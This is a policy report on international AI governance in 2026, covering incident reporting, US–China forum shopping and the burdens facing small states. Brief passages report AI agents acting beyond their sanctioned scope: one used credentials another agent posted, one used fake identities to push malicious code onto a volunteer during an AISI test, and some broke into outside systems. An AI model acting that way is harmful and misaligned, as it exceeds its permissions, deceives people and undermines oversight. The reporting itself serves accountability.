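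Tucker and colleagues object to the choice of case and to how the Panel interpreted the agents' written reasoning. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the input, and does not reveal a motive.

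An agent's notes are evidence of how the incident unfolded, though an investigator shouldn't treat them as a confession. When one agent posted a credential and another used it, the message helped to cause the breach, whether or not the first agent had anything like an intention. An accident investigator with technical staff could test competing explanations by rerunning the models under different conditions, but the Panel has no mandate to do that.

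### When the tester had to report itself

In early August, while OpenAI was presenting details of the breach at a security conference, AISI disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs (about 8 percent). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

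In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer on a real software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The event was therefore probably a hazard under the OECD's definitions, although the volunteer could reasonably consider it an incident.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the agents' full abilities, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. It had no dedicated system for monitoring the test live, and learned of the problem when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception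 by AI models, agreed that monitoring should have been in place but called the experiment reasonable and the disclosure right.

The reporting duties in the EU and California fall on companies that develop or provide AI, so neither would have required AISI to disclose what happened in its own test. AISI disclosed it voluntarily and included a fair amount of embarrassing detail. But AISI also ran the test, detected the problem, investigated it and decided what to publish, and it declined requests for interviews. Governments would not accept that arrangement from an airline, and there is no obvious reason to accept it permanently from a public laboratory.

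AISI also coordinates the Network, so it was well placed to warn the other institutes, most of which will want to run similar tests. The Network's July guidance did not cover how to build a secure environment for testing agents. In response to the AISI incident, an Anthropic spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building these environments. The Network could write those standards without a new mandate.

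### The task with no international home

The OECD counts AI incidents internationally, but its count is limited by its reliance on news reports. Mandatory reports go to national, state or EU authorities, which makes sense because only those authorities can compel a company to file one. They could share the reports they receive, and using the OECD's 29 criteria would make the reports easier to compare.

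Warnings about AI incidents reach other countries mainly when a company decides to publish them. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, but its work is voluntary and focuses on finding and patching software flaws, so it might not cover the behaviour of agents. There is no international agreement on when a warning is due. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed a set that countries could share while keeping their own laws. According to The Future Society (2026), a workshop on AI incidents held by the OECD's experts informed a roundtable of more than 140 officials, researchers and company staff in London in December 2025.

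No international body investigates AI incidents. The OECD classifies news reports, the Network writes guidance on tests, and the UN Panel reviews others' findings. None of them can enter a company after an incident, read its logs and interview the staff who were on duty.

Aviation has no single world investigator, and AI probably doesn't need one either. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, the countries where the aircraft was built and registered can take part, and international rules govern how they share evidence and publish the result. Governments would have to create national AI investigators before similar rules could connect their work.

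## Forum shopping by the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that their governments would warn each other directly about serious AI incidents. They made this agreement outside all the bodies described so far. Over the past year, both governments have chosen which international meetings on AI to lead, which to attend quietly and which to oppose. Some of those choices look like forum shopping, but a government can be absent from a body for other reasons, such as not being invited.

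### What counts as forum shopping

The term "forum shopping" comes from the courts, where a plaintiff who could sue in two places picks the friendlier one. Busch (2007) applied it to governments in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*. A country that thinks another is breaking trade rules can often complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), complain under a regional trade agreement, or not complain at all. Busch argued that the country's choice depends on how many of its own trade relations it wants the resulting precedent to affect.

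Suppose a country that exports beef wants its neighbour to drop a health rule that keeps the beef out. A win at the WTO would set a precedent for every member. But the exporter has a similar health rule against foreign cheese, and other countries could use the precedent to challenge that rule. The exporter would do better to win under their regional agreement, where the ruling affects only the neighbour.

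Governments also look for leverage. Hafner-Burton, in *The Power Politics of Regime Complexity*, found that some of the most important European politics of enforcing human rights took place in trade, a separate subject. Unlike a human rights declaration, a trade agreement gives a government something to offer or withhold. Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, link the growing density of international agreements to overlapping rules, conflicting obligations and confusion about which obligations apply, all of which give governments more room to choose.

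Much of this research is about bodies that can settle disputes or impose penalties. The AI bodies can do neither, so governments have less to gain by shopping among them. A government that does so is choosing where a definition, a testing method or a statement of priorities is written, and who else takes part.

Being excluded from a body, leaving one and founding one are all easy to confuse with forum shopping. An excluded state can't choose to use the body because it has no seat there. A state that leaves a body without taking its business elsewhere has only withdrawn. A state that founds a new body adds another forum, but it is forum shopping only once it moves some business there.

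To count as forum shopping, a decision should pass three tests:

1. The government could have used another body for the same business.
2. It had reason to expect a different result there.
3. It stated a preference between them, or showed one by its conduct.

Even a decision that passes all three may not be strategic. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) includes the specialisation of government agencies among the reasons for forum shopping. When an agriculture ministry goes to the UN's food agency and a trade ministry goes to the WTO, the result is a pattern that nobody at the top of the government chose.

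| Body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and Hiroshima Process | Member of the OECD and the G7 | Outside both |
| Network | Convened the founding meeting; still a member | Not a member |
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | No government nominee | One government nominee |
| UN Panel | Voted against appointing its members | Voted in favour; two nationals serve |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva | Working-level delegation | Took part |
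| Pax Silica | Founder | Not a signatory |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Not a signatory | Founder |

### American opposition at the UN

The United States let the resolution that created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue pass without a vote in August 2025. Six months later it voted against the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel, which the US delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. Later that month, at the AI summit in Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, as did China.

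The United States has held the same position since then. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump made the same argument to President Xi in Shenzhen in November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

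The United States opposed the Panel by voting against it, but this would count as forum shopping only if it had taken the same work to a friendlier forum. The obvious choice was the Safety Report, a scientific review that an ally commissioned and many American researchers help to write. But the United States had stepped back from that too, nominating nobody for the second edition after backing the first. This withdrawal is closest to Busch's option of not complaining anywhere.

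The administration has not tried to replace either report with another international one. It may feel less need for the reports than other governments do, since most frontier developers are American and Executive Order 14409 gives the government a way to see some models before release. Countries with neither developers nor testers lack these other sources of information.

### Why the Network is different

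The Network passes the three tests more easily. A government that wants to influence how the world tests AI models could work through the ITU or press for common methods at the Global Dialogue. The United States does this work mainly in a group of ten that it convened itself. It had good reason to expect a better result there, and got one, since the Network's first full guidance draws its design principles from an American draft. NIST has also said openly that its motives include countering authoritarian influence.

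The same facts also have a less cynical explanation. The Network began under the previous American administration, nine months before the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, so American officials were not choosing it over them at the time. Its members also employ people whose job is to test models, so an engineer with a question about scoring an evaluation would go to the Network first, regardless of politics.

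Both accounts are probably right. Technical quality explains why the United States joined, but not why an administration so hostile to international AI governance has stayed. It has most likely stayed because the Network is small, technical and easy to influence, and cannot turn into a regulator. The United States did not sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which praised the Network's work. It seems willing to write testing guidance with nine partners as long as nobody uses it as the basis for a political commitment.

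Agency specialisation could also explain some of this. NIST attends the Network, the State Department runs partnerships on supply chains, the Treasury leads the talks with China, and the White House science office speaks at the UN. Each may just be dealing with its usual counterparts. These agencies don't always agree. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had to play down differences he had voiced between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But specialisation can't explain the objection to global governance, which Kratsios and the president himself have raised in Delhi, New York and Shenzhen.

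The administration says that global rules would slow innovation and make the United States lose its lead. This position also serves the country's interest, because the leader in AI computing power has the most to lose wherever each state has one vote. That doesn't show that the administration is insincere, but it does suggest that Washington would oppose even a good UN rule.

### Pax Silica

The State Department leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Panama, joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. That brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

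Most of Pax Silica's work is not forum shopping, because no other AI body does it. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million, to build a platform that tracks the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try it first. The United States could not do this work through the UN Panel or the OECD's questionnaire.

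At the June summit, the United States and 34 other nations also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which commits them to a pro-growth approach to AI. As a statement about AI policy, it is closer to the other bodies' work. It appeared ten days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, where an American adviser made much the same case for adoption and growth.

The joint statement is the clearest American example of forum shopping, although it passes the first test only in part. In Geneva, the United States could put its view to nearly every government, but the meeting produced only a summary written by two other countries' ambassadors. In Washington, the United States was the host, knew that its guests wanted secure supplies of chips, and obtained 35 signatures. The expected results were plainly different, and so was the effort, since the United States held a summit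 in Washington but sent a working-level delegation to Geneva.

Hafner-Burton's point about leverage would apply if the United States made access to chips conditional on endorsing its approach to AI policy, because it would have shifted the debate to the area where it has the most leverage. At least 11 of the nations behind the joint statement are not among Pax Silica's 24 signatories, which suggests that the United States did not formally tie the two commitments together. Informal pressure is harder to rule out, because a government that depends on American chips could feel obliged to endorse the American approach without a written condition.

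Joining Pax Silica, the American partnership, hasn't stopped El Salvador and Costa Rica from working at the UN. El Salvador joined at the June summit, and in July its ambassador co-chaired the UN's Geneva Dialogue. Costa Rica joined at the same summit, and its technology minister co-led the discussions on safety shortly afterwards.

### China's seat at the UN

China is outside the G7, the OECD and the Network, mostly because it has been excluded. Countries cannot apply to join the G7, and OECD members decide which countries to invite. When the American government convened the Network, it already had a policy of slowing China's progress in AI. China therefore fails the first test for these bodies, because it had no seat that it could choose not to use.

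Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its Recommendation on AI or take part in GPAI, but China does neither. It may have asked and been refused, or it may never have wanted to join. Neither China nor the OECD seems to have said which.

China participates actively at the UN. Two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese: Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, one of China's leading universities, presents their membership as a sign of the country's active engagement. It praises the UN for letting 193 states speak on an equal footing, and the Panel's report for treating developing countries as more than recipients of technology.

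These are reasonable grounds for preferring the UN, and they are also convenient for the Chinese government. In Geneva most governments wanted capacity and access, which China offers, and the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military uses of AI, and neither can inspect a Chinese company, so a government could support both warmly without expecting to give anything up.

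Funding is one sign of how strongly a government prefers a forum. The Fudan commentary concludes from the Panel's list of donors that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for much of the work done in the name of developing countries. China is not on the list, although its government describes the UN as the right place for this work. Like other member states, it helps pay for the UN staff who support the Panel, but it has not publicly given the Panel anything extra.

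China has also taken part in scientific work that it doesn't lead. It nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, whose secretariat is partly inside the British government. If China were shopping aggressively for science that favored it, it would probably have withheld its name from the report, as the United States did. China has been more cooperative than the United States on scientific assessment.

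### Model evaluation through the ITU

China has chosen the ITU as its forum for work on AI testing. At the ITU's July summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched its initiative to pool testing capabilities.

China expected a different result at the ITU than elsewhere, and showed its preference by launching there. It is doubtful, though, that China meets the first test, having a choice of forums. The Network was closed to China, so Beijing was choosing between the ITU and acting alone, and the ITU is an obvious place for a government that wants other countries to adopt its technical methods. Being left out of a testing group set up by ten governments gave China a strong reason to build support for its methods in a body where it already had a seat.

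So far, the initiative consists mostly of an invitation to join. If its members write their own testing rules, governments will have two sets of rules to choose from, one originating in the United States and the other in China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's largest project is a new international organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its provisional headquarters.

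Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Tanner and colleagues see in the project an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance".

Both descriptions could be true. An organisation could train officials and share computing power for several years, as the Chinese government promises, and then start issuing guidance on AI policy once its members depended on it. The critics have no proof that China plans this, and the Chinese account leaves out why the work needs a new organisation when the ITU, UNESCO and the Global Dialogue already deal with capacity. China's most likely reason for wanting one is control, because it has one vote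 among many at the UN but, as founder and host, would have a large say over the new body's staff and agenda.

Founding the organisation counts as rival-building under the definitions above, but not yet as forum shopping. China had a choice, because it could have put the same effort into the UN, and it clearly expected to have more influence in a body of its own. But it has not moved any business to the organisation. China still does everything at the UN that it did before, and the organisation has not settled any question that another body was considering.

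China would be forum shopping if it lost an argument in one forum and reopened it in the other. For example, the "common understandings" that governments negotiate for 2027 might refer to human rights law in terms that China dislikes. If the new organisation then adopted its own principles without that reference, and China cited them at home and abroad, its conduct would meet all three tests. The same standard should apply to the United States if it answers an unwelcome UN text with another statement from its Pax Silica guests.

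Most governments have joined neither coalition. The 29 founders of the Chinese-led organisation make up 15 percent of the UN's member states, and the 35 signatories of the American statement make up about 18 percent.

### Direct talks since September 2026

The United States and China made their most important recent choice of venue together, by setting up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their economic officials met in New York in September to discuss sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel.

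*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both sides know that the two terms mean the same thing, as they would need to in a warning about an urgent incident.

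In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press reporter Wu (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

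The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The two governments have not published a text, so Bessent's interview is the only source for the details of the military agreement.

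The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

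These agreements cover three kinds of business, and the answer is different for each.

The incident channel between the United States and China isn't an example of forum shopping, because the two countries had no other venue to avoid. No international body passes urgent warnings about AI from one government to another, and the channel fills that gap only for these two countries.

The exchange of testing practices is harder to judge. The Network's members already share these practices, but China isn't a member, while the ITU includes both countries. A private exchange lets the United States learn what Chinese testers do without admitting China to the Network or helping to strengthen a UN agency. It probably also lets both sides say more, since engineers won't discuss how to test a model for cyberattacks in front of 194 delegations. On balance, the exchange passes the tests and is still sensible.

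The military understanding is the best example of the two governments forum shopping together. The UN has long hosted talks on autonomous weapons, and in Geneva Guterres repeated his call for controls on them. The reasons for avoiding the UN are similar to those of the beef exporter in Busch's example. A rule written there would set a precedent for every army, and dozens of countries would have a say in its wording, whereas a private understanding applies to two armies and leaves the two presidents free to decide what "involved" means.

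The United States and China keep their hardest AI problems for talks with each other and leave the general discussion to the UN. Trade disputes tend to follow the opposite pattern. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that governments take the hardest disputes to the WTO and settle easier ones between themselves, because WTO rules limit the use of coercion outside it. No AI body restricts what a powerful state may do elsewhere, so the United States and China have no comparable reason to bring their hardest problems to one.

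An advantage of this arrangement is that an agreement between the two countries covers most of the frontier, because they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Adding 191 other governments would make the agreement slower to reach and perhaps vaguer. A universal agreement would also be less useful than a bilateral one if the United States and China kept only the bilateral one.

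Other countries may learn of incidents late as a result. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is an American ally and a member of the Network, but it isn't part of the new channel. If an American model caused trouble in Australian and Chinese systems at once, Washington would have formally promised to warn Beijing but would have made no similar promise to Canberra. It would presumably warn its ally anyway, but a country with weaker ties to Washington couldn't count on that.

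The channel may also convey less information than the comparison to a nuclear hotline implies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Governments also can't pass on what they don't know. In July, OpenAI itself took days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the White House could not have sent an alert until OpenAI reported the break-in.

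### Whether any rule is weaker

Forum shopping does the most harm when it lets a government escape a rule. For example, a country that expects to lose at the WTO may avoid an obligation by going to a regional panel instead. Neither the United States nor China has avoided an obligation this way, because none of the AI bodies could have imposed one on either country.

Forum shopping doesn't affect the binding rules that already exist. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and California's reporting law covers developers in that state, regardless of which meetings governments attend or what Kratsios tells the Security Council. The UN Panel also went ahead despite American opposition. It met three weeks after the vote and reported on time.

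Voluntary texts are more exposed to forum shopping. If the UN's 2027 document asked developers to let independent testers examine frontier models before release, the United States could answer that it and 34 partners had already endorsed a different approach. China could point to whatever its new organisation had adopted by then. Neither would have broken a promise, but each would find the UN text easier to ignore than if it were the only one. This remains a concern rather than a finding, because it hasn't happened and the strength of an unwritten text can't be measured.

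America's distance from the Panel may matter more for the evidence than for the rules. The Assembly can appoint 40 scientists over American objections, but it can't make an American company show them a model. If Washington treats the Panel as illegitimate, companies that depend on the government's goodwill have one more reason to withhold their data. Four of the Panel's members work for large American firms, so access remains possible, but it depends on people whom the American government could discourage from cooperating.

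If there were two testing manuals, companies could choose the more favorable one as easily as governments could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives unsafe answers to 12 percent of test prompts under the Network's scoring rules and to 5 percent under looser rules that the ITU's members have endorsed. A company selling the model to a health ministry in a third country would show it the 5 percent figure. Both figures would be accurate, but the ministry might never learn of the 12 percent. It could protect itself by naming the testing method in its contract before any company ran a test, but only if someone on its staff knew that there were two.

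## What overlapping forums cost small and developing states

A country's participation burden is the staff, money and expertise it needs to take part usefully in the bodies open to it. Part of that burden is employing someone who knows that there are two testing manuals. The government also needs an invitation, a way to get its delegates to the meeting, and some technical evidence of its own to compare with what companies and larger governments tell it.

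Some governments are not invited to forums, while others are invited to more than they have officials to attend. Critics often call both problems "fragmentation", but fixing one can make the other worse. Every new forum open to all states reduces exclusion, but it also gives overstretched officials more work unless it replaces an older forum.

### Who has a seat

In 2024 the main complaint was exclusion. That year the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, 61 percent of the UN's members, were party to none of them. The Center on International Cooperation repeated the figure in January 2026 as if it were current, but noted that the count covered only initiatives spanning more than one region.

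That figure is now out of date. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries. The United Nations' *FAQ* counts 163 delegations at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. If all of them represented UN members, only 30 member states did not attend. If the Dialogue were included in the count, no member state would be excluded from every forum, but developing states' standing still varies widely from one body to another.

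| Body | Seats that developing states have | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI work, with GPAI | India and Brazil, among others, through GPAI | OECD members decide which countries may join the OECD |
| Hiroshima Process | Friends Group members such as Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia and Viet Nam | The G7 decides the text of the code |
| Network | Kenya | No other African country and no Latin American one |
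| Safety Report, 2026 edition | Nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, among others | Nominees comment; the writers decide |
| UN Panel | Eight of 40 members from African states; one developing-country co-chair | Members do not represent governments |
| Global Dialogue | Every member state; one developing-country co-chair | Up to two days a year; co-chairs' summary only |

Some governments also take part as guests. Tanner and colleagues report that France brought Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya into the G7's AI discussions in 2026, but the next G7 presidency can invite other countries instead.

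Africa's eight of the Panel's 40 seats, or 20 percent, is low compared with its 28 percent of UN member states but about right for its population, which is just under a fifth of the world's. The share matters less than it seems because no African government can instruct the Panel's members. Kenya's government, by contrast, holds its own seat in the Network and has influence over the testing guidance, but it has no mandate to speak for the other 53 African states.

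The day after the Geneva meeting, the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group whose members include technology companies and civil society organisations, co-hosted a discussion of how it had gone. Its *Report on Designing AI Governance* records the view that the safety institutes "are dominated by the West" and that most countries lack the skills and resources to participate. The lack of skills and resources seems the more important problem. Members of the institutes' Network write guidance and run joint tests, so a government with no testers would gain little from joining. If the Network admitted every state, many that are now excluded would mostly face more work than they could handle.

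Even states that attend may not get to speak. The governmental plenary in Geneva ended with countries still waiting to speak, and the chair apologised to them. The automatic transcript published by the United Nations appears to show the chair cutting off Somalia's minister and the American representative mid-sentence, so the time limit applied to large states too.

### The 2026 calendar of a small foreign ministry

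The table below shows the main international AI meetings that a developing country could have attended in 2026 if it belonged to the UN and the Hiroshima Process's Friends Group, but not to the G7, the OECD or the Network. It also includes two UN-convened forums on general digital policy, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum and the Internet Governance Forum, because governments discuss AI at both.

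| 2026 | Meeting | Delegates | Delegate-days in meetings | Delegate-days travelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 February | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| March | Hiroshima Friends Group, Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6–11 July | Global Dialogue, AI for Good summit and WSIS Forum, Geneva | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Late in the year | Internet Governance Forum, Nairobi | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | | 23 | 10 |

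The estimate assumes a day's travel each way, with one day of meetings in Tokyo and five in Nairobi. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the dates of the Geneva week. The country sends two people to Geneva because the Dialogue held up to two thematic discussions at once.

Attendance therefore takes 33 delegate-days, but preparation usually takes longer than the meeting itself. Suppose each delegate-day in a meeting requires two more at home to read the papers, agree a position with other ministries and report back. That adds 46 days, for a total of 79, a little over a third of one official's 220-day working year. With only one day of preparation for each meeting day, the total is 56, or about a quarter of the year.

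This estimate is probably low because it leaves out the UN's regional and online consultations, which began in January, and the meetings that a state attends by choice. A government that also sent one person to the Pax Silica summit in Washington and another to Shanghai for the founding of China's new organisation would need about 98 days, assuming three days of meetings in Shanghai. Twenty-five of its 42 days of travel and meetings would fall within about four weeks, from late June to late July, when the UN Panel also published its first report.

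A ministry with its own AI unit could cover 98 days of meetings a year. In a small ministry, the same official probably also covers telecommunications, cybersecurity and trade, and has no deputy to send when two meetings overlap. The burden is hardly smaller for a small country, so the Maldives, with about half a million people, needs nearly as many delegate-days as India to follow the same meetings.

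Small states are hurt by having to follow several meetings on the same subject when they can't tell in advance which one will matter. Participants in the Geneva discussion told the Global Network Initiative that clashing meetings made it hard to keep track of the conversations they needed to influence. South Centre argues that the growing number of high-level events has pushed developing countries' priorities aside. But it also praises the New Delhi summit, another such event, for putting those priorities at the centre, so the link is looser than its argument suggests.

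The number of days also doesn't measure what the official understands. Before Geneva, a well-prepared delegate would have read the Panel's report and at least the relevant parts of the much longer Safety Report. Judging the claims in them requires some knowledge of how evaluations work and why they fail, which takes a long time to acquire. Producing evidence at home is harder still. Even Germany, with one of the world's largest economies, told the Geneva plenary only in July 2026 that it would establish a national AI safety and security institute.

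### Why governments ranked capacity-building first

In the consultations before Geneva, the Group of 77 and China, whose 134 developing countries make up nearly 70 percent of the UN's members, gave the fullest explanation of why governments put capacity-building first. In its statement to the Dialogue, the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It accepted that transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias were essential, but said all countries needed concrete support to put them into practice.

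Indonesia's minister summed this up as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister, Chadrik Namalomba, described what happens when compliance comes first, saying, "We lack the scale, yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". Suppose an international text says that governments should have AI systems independently tested before hospitals use them. Britain already has people who could do this. Malawi, which still lacks reliable electricity, would have to hire and train testers, rely on foreign ones or go without the product.

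A delegate also needs a national policy to defend. Chad's minister told the plenary that his country had no general framework for AI and was still writing its strategy. A delegate in that position can state principles but would struggle to judge whether a particular sentence in a draft would help or harm the country.

Aneja and Gupta, two Indian researchers, object to the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They argue that it obscures who profits from spreading a brittle and risky technology, and whether AI works in development projects at all. Their objection is strong against capacity-building that consists of selling AI to poor countries, but much weaker against training regulators, who might use the training to refuse a bad product.

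Governments use the same word for both. Namalomba asked for investment in energy, computing power and human skills, but only the investment in skills would help his officials follow an international negotiation. The Maldives' minister, Ali Ehsan, came closer to describing the participation burden when he said the AI divide was one of people and skills as well as access to tools. His government had carried out a national readiness assessment with UNESCO and set up a competency centre to coordinate AI across its ministries, and such work gives a country much more to contribute to international discussions.

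Fragmented rules also cost businesses money. Rwandan minister Paula Ingabire said that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand when each market has different rules. A start-up in Kigali that wants to sell in five countries may need five sets of legal advice, while a large American company can spread that expense over far more customers.

### What small states gain from many forums

Many forums give small states more chances to be heard. Countries outside the Network can't help write its testing guidance, but they could raise the treatment of their languages in New Delhi in February and again in Geneva in July. If the same governments controlled every forum, a refusal in one would be final.

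Small and middle-sized states also start initiatives. Bahrain told the Geneva plenary that it was leading exploratory work on a global AI treaty with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Thailand offered to be a place where other governments could test AI rules. These proposals add to other governments' calendars, so large powers aren't the only ones crowding them.

Competition between the United States and China should give small states some bargaining power, since both offer technology and partnerships. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. Having two suppliers is still better than having one, provided the state has the expertise to compare them and something both sides want, such as a port, a mineral deposit or a vote at the UN.

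Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that outside powers can use selective incentives to break up Africa's collective position. One government may get good terms by negotiating on its own with Washington or Beijing. If every African government does so, they all lose the leverage they would have had together, and the early deals may leave less for governments that negotiate later.

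The clearest gain for small states is that General Assembly practice has let them run meetings, which they could never do in the G7. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, co-chaired the first Dialogue and co-wrote the only official account of what governments said there. The ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country with fewer than 50,000 people, will have the same role in 2027, when governments will also negotiate a text. Aneja and Gupta see the choice of El Salvador and Estonia for the first meeting as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western governments.

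A co-chair can decide which subjects get time and how to describe a disagreement. The job also takes up a small mission's staff for months, and a co-chair has to be even-handed, which makes it awkward to press their own government's demands. The post is better seen as a source of influence for small states in general than as a benefit to the one that holds it.

In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that different systems can read, and evaluation methods for several languages. Regulators could keep their own rules. The proposal would directly reduce the burden of overlapping forums, because an official who had learned one vocabulary could read every body's papers, and a small developer would not have to pay for the same certification twice.

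States with two or three specialists probably gain on balance from having so many forums, because they can choose where to focus their effort, but a state with no specialists can't use most of the invitations it gets.

### Paying for travel and sharing delegates

The UN's first remedy was to help people travel to Geneva. It lists four contributors to travel and other support: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry, and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. None is an AI company and only one is a government, which is a modest response given how many governments say they care about the problem.

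The Böll fellowship paid for travel and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. That was enough for the two-day Dialogue but not the rest of the week's events. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* invited activists, local officials, students, researchers and technologists from countries that receive development aid. Bringing them was worthwhile, and some may know more about AI than their national delegations, but it did not add officials to understaffed foreign ministries.

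Civil society groups also asked for practical help with visas, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). A fellowship does not help someone whose visa arrives a week late, and applicants will have to deal with US visas because the next Dialogue is in New York.

Online meetings would reach more people for less money. The Center on International Cooperation recommended virtual consultations open to every mission and hybrid sessions in which small missions could take part fully. But travel accounts for only 10 of the 79 days in the estimate above, so moving every meeting online would save about an eighth of the official's time and would not reduce the reading.

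Holding meetings in the same place helps, and Chatham House recommends keeping the Dialogue alongside the two older Geneva events. If the three had taken place in separate weeks, a country sending two delegates to each would have spent another eight days travelling. But AI for Good opened on 7 July, the second day of the Dialogue, so a small delegation had to miss part of one or the other. Holding the events one after the other would avoid the clash and still save most of the travel time.

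Regional representation could save far more, because neighbouring states can divide up the meetings, share notes and let one delegation speak for all. Research ICT Africa wants African governments to bring a coordinated position to negotiations, based on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, arguing that otherwise each will keep negotiating alone with the dominant regulatory blocs. A joint position is feasible. Ingabire told the plenary that 49 African countries had adopted a common declaration on AI in Kigali the year before.

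A state that speaks through a group can say only what the members agree on. Uruguay's delegation delivered the Group of 77's statement, which leaves out human rights law, although Uruguay itself had called for it. A country that relied entirely on the group would have had no way to make that point. Small states would do best to let their regional group handle routine subjects and assign their own officials to the few on which they disagree with their neighbours.

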